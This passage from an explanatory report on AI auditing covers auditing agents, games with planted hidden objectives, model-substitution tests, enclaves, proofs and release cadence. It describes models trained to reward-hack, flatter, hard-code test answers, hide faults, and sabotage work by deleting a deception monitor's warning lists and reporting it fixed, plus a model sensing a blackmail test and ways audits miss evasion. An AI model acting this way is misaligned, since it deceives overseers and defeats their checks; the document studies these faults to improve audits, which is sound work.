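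An auditor could not use these scores to claim that, for example, "the model deceives 2% of users", because they depend on which situations people chose to write, and many of the seeds are deliberately extreme. Anthropic says the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, though they can show that one model behaves worse than another. They are also somewhat noisy. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85.

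The simulated users are not very convincing. Anthropic compared their messages with human chats and found that the simulated users used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked almost six times as many questions per message. A target model that detects the test may behave better than usual. Anthropic has since released a third version of Petri, with an add-on that runs tests using the target's real instructions and surrounding software.

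### Looking for faults that somebody planted

It is hard to tell how good an auditing agent is by testing it on an ordinary model, because if it finds nothing, there may have been nothing to find. Researchers address this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a particular fault and another group, or an agent, tries to discover it without being told what it is.

Marks and colleagues (2025) set up an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from its training process by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. That is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to show how often human audits would succeed, and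 people who know the answer can't play the same game again.

An agent can play the same game repeatedly because every run starts fresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) tested an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. The agent solved the game in 13% of runs. It tended to stick with an early theory, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be somewhat high because the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent.

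Anthropic tested two other agents at the same time. One builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced, much as with the grader's thousand false alarms.

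AuditBench made the games much more varied. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, another subtly favoured Russia's interests, and a third wrote code that passed tests by hard-coding the answers. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

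The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. At the end of each run it made up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if an automated grader matched any of them to the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool got 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Has the target continue a piece of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
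| User sampling, with a helper model | Has the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Supplies the opening words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri results | Supplies transcripts and summaries from earlier Petri tests | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, which writes many varied inputs, the first three tools did no better than ordinary chat. One reason is that the agent hardly used them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. With honesty steering, the target often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent then investigated those.

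The agent still had some impressive successes, such as detecting a model that flattered Anthropic researchers. Chat alone rarely exposed the flattery because the model behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had the model write users' messages, it wrote as users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

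The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The hardest group had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had been trained not to confess it, using examples of confessions to avoid. On that group, most tools made the agent perform slightly worse. The agent could also succeed while making nine wrong guesses, which someone would have to rule out in a real audit. An agent using one of today's strongest models would probably score higher, though a stronger target might also be better at hiding.

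### A person and an agent together

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tried something closer to a real audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing program that watches for deceptive AI behaviour, deleted the lists of warning signs and reported that the program was fixed.

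Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, with the same settings that Anthropic uses in its pre-release audits. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in those audits, then had two hours to work out which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

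The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it condensed thousands of them into a report. Even the harmless models in this experiment misbehaved fairly often, so a few cases of deliberate sabotage barely changed the averages. Bowman found those cases by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

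So the person was essential here, but for a narrow task that better software might take over. A more serious limitation is that these saboteurs made no effort to hide. Treutlein and colleagues suggest next trying saboteurs that hide or are aware of being tested.

### Shared blind spots and unplanted faults

If one company makes both the grader and the model under test, it may have trained both on similar data with similar ideas of good behaviour, so the grader may fail to recognise the model's mistakes. In the Petri pilot, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower scores for misaligned behaviour than other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were closer to theirs. Anthropic describes the evidence of such bias as slight.

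An obvious response is to use graders from several companies, as the Petri pilot did, with five models from three developers taking turns as auditor and judge. Developers can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI developer controls it. The transfer helps with the design of the tests, but whoever runs Petri still has to pick a model as the judge, and the most capable ones come from the companies that most need auditing.

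A second grader is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the million-output example, a second grader with the same error rates could recheck the thousand false alarms and leave about one, if its errors were independent of the first grader's. If both misjudge the same odd phrasing, most of the thousand will remain. An auditor who sends only flagged outputs to the second grader will not catch any faults that the first one missed.

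An agent that finds planted faults may still miss faults nobody thought to plant. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow training used to plant faults leaves traces, which may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults arose by accident. An agent's failures in these games are therefore more informative than its successes, because if it misses a planted loyalty to Russia, there is little reason to trust it to find one that arose by accident.

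Anthropic replies that its agents have also found behaviours nobody planted, including a tendency in Claude 4 to drift into a state the company calls "spiritual bliss". This shows that the agents can find behaviours outside test games, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other behaviours there were to find.

### Who answers for the result?

Suppose a grader passes a harmful output, the auditor gives a clean opinion, and someone gets hurt. The developer could blame the auditor, the auditor could blame the grader, and the company that sold the grader could point to its terms of service. In financial audit, the question of who is responsible is fairly settled. Svetlana Gadzhieva, writing for CalCPA, California's society of accountants, explains that the auditor is professionally responsible for relying on a tool's wrong output without checking it, and that vendors'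 contracts disclaim liability.

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* also requires financial auditors who rely on information produced by the company they are auditing to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. If a developer gave its auditor a million labels from its own grader, the same rule would require the auditor to find out whether the grader saw every output or only those someone had selected. The auditor would also have people relabel a sample, or check who can change the grader's instructions and whether anyone measures its error rates again after a change.

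A newer paragraph covers electronic information that the company received from outside, such as purchase orders from customers. It applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test whether the company altered it or test the controls that should prevent this. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets auditors skip the separate testing if there is no more than a remote possibility that someone altered the information enough to make it unreliable. For the furniture shop, the equivalent would be test results that it received from its AI vendor and passed on to the auditor.

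Two other rules in AS 1105 would carry over well to AI audits. More evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so a million labels from a grader with unknown error rates are still weak evidence. The auditor also has to resolve any conflict between pieces of evidence. An auditor following that rule could not have accepted a reassuring summary of the saboteurs while individual transcripts showed them deleting safety checks.

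The standard is less clear about the auditor's own AI tools. The new paragraph in the recent amendments concerns information that the company supplies, so Gadzhieva goes beyond the wording in reading the amendments as requiring auditors to evaluate the reliability of such tools' outputs. Gadzhieva also notes in CalCPA's companion article that the amendments don't cover AI specifically. Inspectors have still faulted firms that used AI to pick out unusual accounting entries without documenting how they had calibrated the tool or dealt with false positives, whether or not the tool was right. AS 1105 doesn't bind people who audit AI models, but they could adopt most of it with little rewriting.

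### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Graders and most auditing agents work from what a model writes, including its reasoning. That reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

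Anthropic has therefore been developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes their use on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, but did not mention a test. The translation of its internal activity included the phrase "safety evaluation context". A grader that read only the transcript would have accepted the refusal and the stated reasons as genuine. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected awareness of being tested more than 5% of the time, while in most of them the model almost never mentioned it.

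These translations can also be wrong, so an auditor would have to measure their error rates, as with any other grader. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use monitors that inspect internal activity directly.

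## What must an auditor be able to see?

Anthropic's tool for translating a model's internal activity into words is useful only to someone who can observe that activity, and outside auditors usually can't. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) was an early explanation of why this matters. As far as was publicly known at the time, outside auditors of the leading models mostly sent questions and read answers. Two years later, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. They list 37 things a company could give an auditor, from an interface for querying the model to casual conversations with employees.

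### From the public product to the boardroom

The deeper the access, the more kinds of claim an auditor can test:

| What the auditor sees | A claim it can test | A claim it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The product refuses 500 chosen requests for help with a weapon | The model would be little help with the weapon even without its safeguards |
| An extended interface | The model would be little help with the weapon even without its safeguards | The model doesn't work out its users' political views |
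| The model's internals | The model doesn't work out its users' political views | The developer never trained the model on pirated books |
| Training data and records | The developer never trained the model on pirated books | The safety team could have stopped the release |
| Staff and decision papers | The safety team could have stopped the release | The product refuses the 500 requests |

An auditor using the public product has the same access as any customer, which Casper and colleagues call black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much, because the outputs are concrete evidence about the particular system. A single bad output proves that a fault exists. But the auditor can't tell from a refusal whether the model refused or a separate filter caught the request, and so can't say what would happen if someone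 got around the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying fault.

An extended interface might let an auditor query a version of the model without safeguards, see the probability of each possible next word, or train the model further. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. An auditor who repeats this training can learn whether dangerous knowledge is gone or only hidden.

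Access to the internals covers the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and the activity they produce when it runs. These let an auditor calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use a program to search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model flatters its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't do this, but one with access to the internals can also train a simple classifier to tell from the model's activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics.

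This is better evidence than many harmless conversations, but the classifier may be too weak to find the information. Deeper access also doesn't guarantee a better result. In the AuditBench experiments with planted faults, an agent that could alter the target's internal activity succeeded less often than one that could only chat.

An auditor can use training data and records to trace where a model came from. Researchers who searched public training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor could search a private dataset in the same way for pirated books or for questions from the auditor's own test. Records of computing use could reveal a large training run that the developer never mentioned. However, Brundage and colleagues say such accounting is technically hard, and that less thorough audits will have to rely on what the developer reports.

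Decision papers include board minutes, approval emails and incident reports. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily." In his view, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He adds that the audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand.

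Financial auditors rank asking staff as the weakest way to test a control, but staff can still tell an auditor where to look for stronger evidence. Suppose a form shows the head of safety approved a release at 11.50 p.m. the night before launch. An engineer can tell the auditor in five minutes that the last test results arrived the next morning. The auditor can then confirm this from the system's logs, which would have taken weeks to search without the tip.

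In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. This would give auditors the access to people that Chiodo wants them to have, but Chiodo worries that they would make friends at the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

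### What developers fear, and what they can offer

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what auditors see. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying and remove its safeguards. Training methods are trade secrets, and logs contain users' private conversations. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another, and that export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing some material. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, since developers regularly recruit each other's researchers.

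A developer could let auditors read sensitive material on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members see the other company's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. In an AI audit, two auditors might sign a restrictive agreement, read the training recipe on a monitored computer, and give their colleagues only a conclusion. The developer could also divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything.

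Auditors can also work remotely, without holding the weights. They write a test program on a mock model, and the developer runs it on the real one and returns the results. Deciding which results are safe to return is difficult because some can reveal the weights. A layer of a model multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights, so an auditor who sees the inputs and the products for enough different examples can solve for the weights with school algebra. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

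A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner can't look into, can protect both the weights and the auditor's test questions. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software from OpenMined for such tests, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material for the auditor when it is too sensitive to share at all. This is the weakest of the answers. When an AI agent that nobody had tampered with summarised transcripts of three planted saboteurs, its summaries exposed only one. An auditor would at least need to choose the questions, test the summariser on documents with known contents, and have one trusted person read a sample of the originals.

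Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors treat missing evidence in much the same way.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate" as a complement to internal work (*Third-Party Assessments*, 2025). Developers would choose when to involve assessors and how deeply. The forum acknowledges that repeating a developer's tests often uncovers mistakes, such as biased scoring or results that change with small differences in wording. But it warns that exact repetition may be impractical when a test depends on trade secrets or on infrastructure that the developer can't securely share.

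That warning is fair for an assessor working off site, but it applies much less to one who reruns the test on site, using the developer's own machines.

### Is it the model that customers use?

Suppose an auditor gets all the access in the table and reports on a model in March. By June, the provider may be serving the furniture shop's customers a cheaper model, or the same model with its weights rounded to fewer digits to save memory. An auditor on the premises could compare the files on the servers with the audited ones, but only on the servers the provider chose to show. Researchers have developed three ways to check from outside.

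### Comparing outputs

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the question as one of statistics. Their test works as follows:

1. Take 25 short passages from Wikipedia and ask for a continuation of each.
2. Collect about 10 continuations per passage from a trusted copy of the model, and as many from the service.
3. Line up pairs of continuations of the same passage and count how often they have the same character in the same position.
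4. Add the average agreement within each group, and subtract twice the average agreement between the groups.
5. Repeat the calculation many times on samples from the trusted copy alone, to see how large the result gets by chance.

Suppose two continuations from the trusted copy agree at 20% of positions, two from the service agree at 30%, and one from each agree at 20%. The result is 20 + 30 − 2 × 20 = 10, whereas identical models would give about zero. The result is higher here because the service's continuations agree with each other more often than the trusted copy's do.

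In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered four of Meta's Llama models, the largest with 70 billion parameters (weights). Eleven deviated from Meta's published weights. The team counted a service as deviating only if it differed from both the full-precision version and the usual 16-bit one. One service's version of a Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test, but the team didn't share the results with any of the companies before publication.

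A failed test shows that the outputs differ, but not why or whether the difference matters. A pass is weaker evidence, since in simulations the test's median detection rate across several kinds of model change was 77.4%. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers, warns that a pass doesn't certify that a service is faithful.

Later tests catch complete substitutions more reliably. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) used 250 requests per audit and separated honest services from substitutes across 240 pairings of 16 models. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money and rejected none of 16 honest services. With only 16 honest services tested, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

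Tests for swapped models can falsely accuse honest providers, because honest providers also change their setups. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's own standing instructions to the model can make text-based tests reject the right model. It instead compares which tools the model chooses, and it caught the substitution in all 630 pairs tested. *CertClaim* (2026) argues more generally that a test with a single reference setup can mistake an authorised change for a swap.

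A service trying to avoid detection would also swap the model on only some requests, which *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies as the hard case to detect. If a service diverts 5% of requests, only about 12 of 250 test answers will come from the cheaper model. A service that recognised the test questions could send all of them to the model it claims to use.

Auditors also need reference outputs to compare a service's outputs with. The weights of Claude and GPT are secret, so outsiders can check a reseller against the developer's official service but can't check the official service itself. An auditor with access could save a few thousand outputs during the audit and compare the public service's outputs with them every month.

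### Tests inside sealed hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used secure enclaves to tie a test result to a particular model:

1. The enclave starts from published software, and its chip signs a fingerprint of that software with a key nobody can extract.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
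3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that joins fingerprints of the model and the test to the score. Anyone can read the statement in a public log.
4. When a customer uses the service, a second enclave loads the model, refuses to run if the fingerprint is wrong, and attaches a signed statement to each answer.

The customer learns that the answer came from a model that got a certain score on a certain test, and neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, after rounding its weights to 4 bits to fit the enclave's memory. Processing 100,000 tokens (word pieces) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), and at the measured speed would take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes. Most of the gap arose because these enclaves run on general-purpose processors.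 The team expects an enclave on a suitable GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

Everyone has to trust the maker of the hardware, which here was Amazon. Using several makers' enclaves would make the score harder to fake but the weights easier to steal, since breaking any one enclave would expose them. The scheme also lets a developer test a rounded model and serve the full one. The signatures then prove that one came from the other, but not that they behave alike. Signing a score also doesn't show that the test was a good one.

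*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) extends the idea to models that score grant applications. Applicants write the inputs here, unlike in a safety test, where the auditor does, so the enclave has to handle proposals that may contain hidden instructions to the model.

### Proofs that hide the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince others that it did a calculation correctly without showing them the secret numbers it used. Roughly, the developer writes every intermediate number into a huge table, along with equations that hold only if the calculation is right. It then publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that prevents it from changing the table later. Random checks will almost certainly catch a false result, because the mathematics spreads any error across the whole table. Random masking keeps the checks from revealing the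 secret numbers.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a model's training. The developer commits to its training data, proves that each training step followed the stated method, and commits to the final weights. An outsider then asks a question about the data or the model, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof.

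For example, a photographer could ask whether any training picture resembled hers. Checking this cost $108 for about 1,000 pictures of flowers. Checking whether a film recommender was suppressing an item cost about $10, and the most thorough audit, which required training the recommender twice, cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that a large American company pays about $13 million for a financial audit, but the comparison favors their method because their models were tiny.

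The proof reveals the model's design and does not protect against poisoned data. If the developer starts from a public model that somebody else trained, the photographer learns nothing about the pictures used for that earlier training.

Proving the whole training of a large language model this way still takes far too much computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by proving a test result instead. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't prepare the model for them. This order would be worth copying in ordinary audits too. But the proof covers how well the model predicts texts the auditor supplies, which may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a long conversation.

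The developer needs a proof for each answer to show that a customer got the committed model. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* called this computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, Solberg (2026) had done it in *Sable* for a model with 32 billion, at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Sable doesn't hide the weights, which would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides them, and according to Solberg it handles a Llama model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active per token.

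Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds slightly differently from one machine to the next. Sable's version ranks the same token first as the original at 86.3% of positions. A company that wants to offer these proofs has to serve customers the whole-number version.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the service as it is and proves only a random sample of the computation. If half of the computation is wrong, each check has a 50% chance of missing it, so 105 checks all miss it with probability 0.5¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that retried 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with a probability below one in a trillion. But at this setting a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. *Towards Verifiable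 AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also commits to the computation and reveals only parts of it. Its commitment took 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof of a 7-billion-parameter model, but its proofs include some of the weights.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time or cost | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Training, and answers about the data or model | Small image and recommender models | About $10 to $8,456 per audit | That the data was not poisoned |
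| Liang and colleagues | A score on texts chosen after the commitment | 13 billion parameters, adding up timings of separate parts on synthetic data | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | That customers get this model |
| Solberg | A whole answer, including random choices of words | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | That the whole-number version behaves like the original |
| Anthropic's FlashProve | By default, one token of an answer | 400 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU | Random choices of words; whether the answer was cut short |
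| Song | That most of the computation was right | 0.6 billion parameters in the main test; larger models in reduced tests | 450 seconds | Up to half of the computation, by default |

FlashProve is the most relevant of these to a company with secret weights, but it isn't ready for a service the size of ChatGPT. Solberg reports that one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. At 24 requests per batch, as in the speed test, ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 would have used up a commitment in under ten minutes.

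A customer who receives a valid proof still needs to know that the committed model is the one the auditor examined. So the auditor would have to compute the commitment from the audited weights and print it in the report. The printed commitment would match the deployed model only until the developer released a new version.

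## How can an audit keep up with new releases?

New versions arrive much faster than audit reports. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company launched 16 models on 13 dates between 5 February and 9 November 2026, an average of one launch date every 23 days. It also withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after launch. A twelve-month SOC 2 period that began on that model's launch day would have ended the day before the withdrawal, and the auditor would still have had to write the report.

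### One year of launches beside the audit calendar

Suppose an accountant examines Anthropic's controls for the twelve months to 30 September 2026 and issues the report on 31 December. This timing is typical of a Type 2 report.

| Launch in 2026 | Claude model | Days on offer before the period ended |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | 238 |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 | 226 |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview (by invitation) | 177 |
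| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | 168 |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | 126 |
| 9 June | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | 95, allowing for a suspension |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 93 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 69 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | 30 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 9 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | 3 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | 0 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | 0 |

To comply with US export controls, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 June until 1 July (Willison, 2026).

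A customer who receives this report on 31 December and buys Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, gets no evidence about that model. Sonnet 5.5 was available for only three days of the period. The report would cover seven models that Anthropic retired between January and August.

The report would still be useful for judging the release process. If every model has to pass the same approval control, the accountant could test that control on all 13 launch dates in the period, two of which fell in late 2025. Those tests would be decent evidence of how Anthropic approves models, though they wouldn't prove that anyone followed the process in November.

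Other audit cycles are slower. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, so the certificate's three-year term should end around January 2028. If the auditors visit every January, all 16 models in the table came out between two visits. Updating standards takes even longer. If approved, the AICPA's draft SOC 2 criteria would become mandatory 14 months after publication. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would launch models on about 18 more dates in that time.

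### Changes without a new name

A launch is at least easy to notice. Much of what shapes a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

Claude gets standing instructions, called a system prompt, at the start of every conversation in Anthropic's own apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points to two versions for Claude Haiku 4.5, dated 15 October 2025 and 18 January 2026. An outside auditor can't reconstruct all the system prompts in use, because Anthropic doesn't publish the versions used in chats with web search on. For current models, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it publishes one version, used in some chats with web search off.

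Changes to a model's tools can also make an audit finding outdated, and an old finding can overstate the risk as well as understate it. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic stopped agents on its managed service from opening web addresses that had not already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message. This makes it harder for an attacker to trick an agent into leaking private data by including it in a web address. A penetration test from September might therefore make the service look less secure than it now is.

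Opus 4.7 has been on sale since April. On 3 November, Anthropic listed it among the models whose text carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the text as AI-generated. Such watermarks usually work by slightly changing which words the model chooses. An auditor who compared outputs from November with outputs saved in April might see a difference and wrongly suspect that the model had been replaced.

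Safeguards can change even faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, is dated 9 June. By 11 June it had a changelog, according to which an earlier edition had described the "initial version" of one set of safeguards.

### Faults found faster than people can fix them

Computer security gives some idea of what would happen if auditors tested faster, because AI has already made software flaws much easier to find. By mid-November 2026, the bodies that assign numbers to software flaws worldwide had recorded more than 100,000 new ones since January, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The figure comes from the security firm VulnCheck, which attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but the median time from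 publication to first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to find flaws in important software. It also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of some of the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the ledger as of 2 November:

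| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The figure of 217 probably understates the number of repairs. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, and 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The share repaired is therefore about 4% or 12%, depending on the definition. Patches also take time, and many of the reports are recent.

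Fixes are still falling further behind. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's total rose by 11,813 candidate flaws between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. That may explain the harsh tone, but it doesn't affect the figures.

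Anthropic calls independent human review the "rate limiting step", and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 candidates. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he went through, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed assessment. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down by May, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

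An auditing agent that tests each new model overnight would probably create the same queue of unresolved faults, because someone at the developer still has to confirm each fault, decide how serious it is, and repair it without breaking something else. To judge whether a developer is keeping up, an auditor should therefore ask how long the oldest serious fault has been waiting, since the number of faults found gives little indication of how quickly the developer resolves them.

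### Less time before release

Testers also get less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers of its o3 model less than a week for safety checks, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. OpenAI attributed the shorter timetable to more efficient methods, including automated tests. Automation can run a fixed set of questions faster, but one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A week is too short to find such capabilities unless testers already know where to look.

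A developer could save time by building on its earlier assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, notes that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend). It adds that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. This shortcut is sensible as long as the comparison holds. An auditor would want the developer to write down before testing what result would count as "more capable", because it is tempting to decide this after seeing the scores, with a launch date approaching.

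Companies that only use AI are often further behind. For a 2025 IBM report, the Ponemon Institute surveyed 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches and found that 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Only 34% of those with a policy, or about one in eight of all those surveyed, regularly checked for AI tools that staff were using without permission. The share among all companies could well be higher, because breached organisations may be worse run than average and IBM sells AI governance software.

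### Continuous auditing

Financial auditors have had a partial answer since 1991, when Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described "continuous auditing" at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. AT&T's billing system was too large and busy to audit by sampling old bills once a year. Their software took figures from the system's reports as it ran, compared them with each other and with set limits, and raised an alarm for the auditor to investigate when figures were inconsistent or outside the limits.

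The furniture shop could do something similar by giving its agent the same 500 test complaints every night. If the agent normally gets 97% right, it will make about 15 mistakes a night, and an alarm set at 27 mistakes would go off by chance roughly once a year. If the agent's true accuracy fell to 95%, the alarm would go off on a bit more than a third of nights, with about a 90% chance of doing so at least once within five nights. A fall to 96.5% could easily go unnoticed for a month. A lower threshold would catch it sooner but would cause false alarms much more often.

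The US government is trying continuous checks on a large scale. FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, began a redesign called 20x in March 2025. Under the older process, a provider wrote a security plan that could run to hundreds of pages, and an assessor tested the controls every year. Under 20x, the provider has to meet a list of "key security indicators" and shows this largely through automatic checks with machine-readable results. An independent assessor examines whether the checks measure what the provider claims.

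FedRAMP also sorts changes by size. A provider makes routine changes without notice, reports "adaptive" changes afterwards, and announces "transformative" ones in advance. Sorting changes this way would be useful for AI, but somebody would have to decide which kind of change a new model is. A shop that switches to the next version of Claude might change only one line in its settings, yet every answer its customers get would come from a different model.

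The automatic checks work well for cloud security because a program can check whether every database has its encryption turned on. No similar check exists for a model's honesty, so continuous auditing of a model still depends on test questions and graders, both of which introduce errors.

### Findings that can lapse

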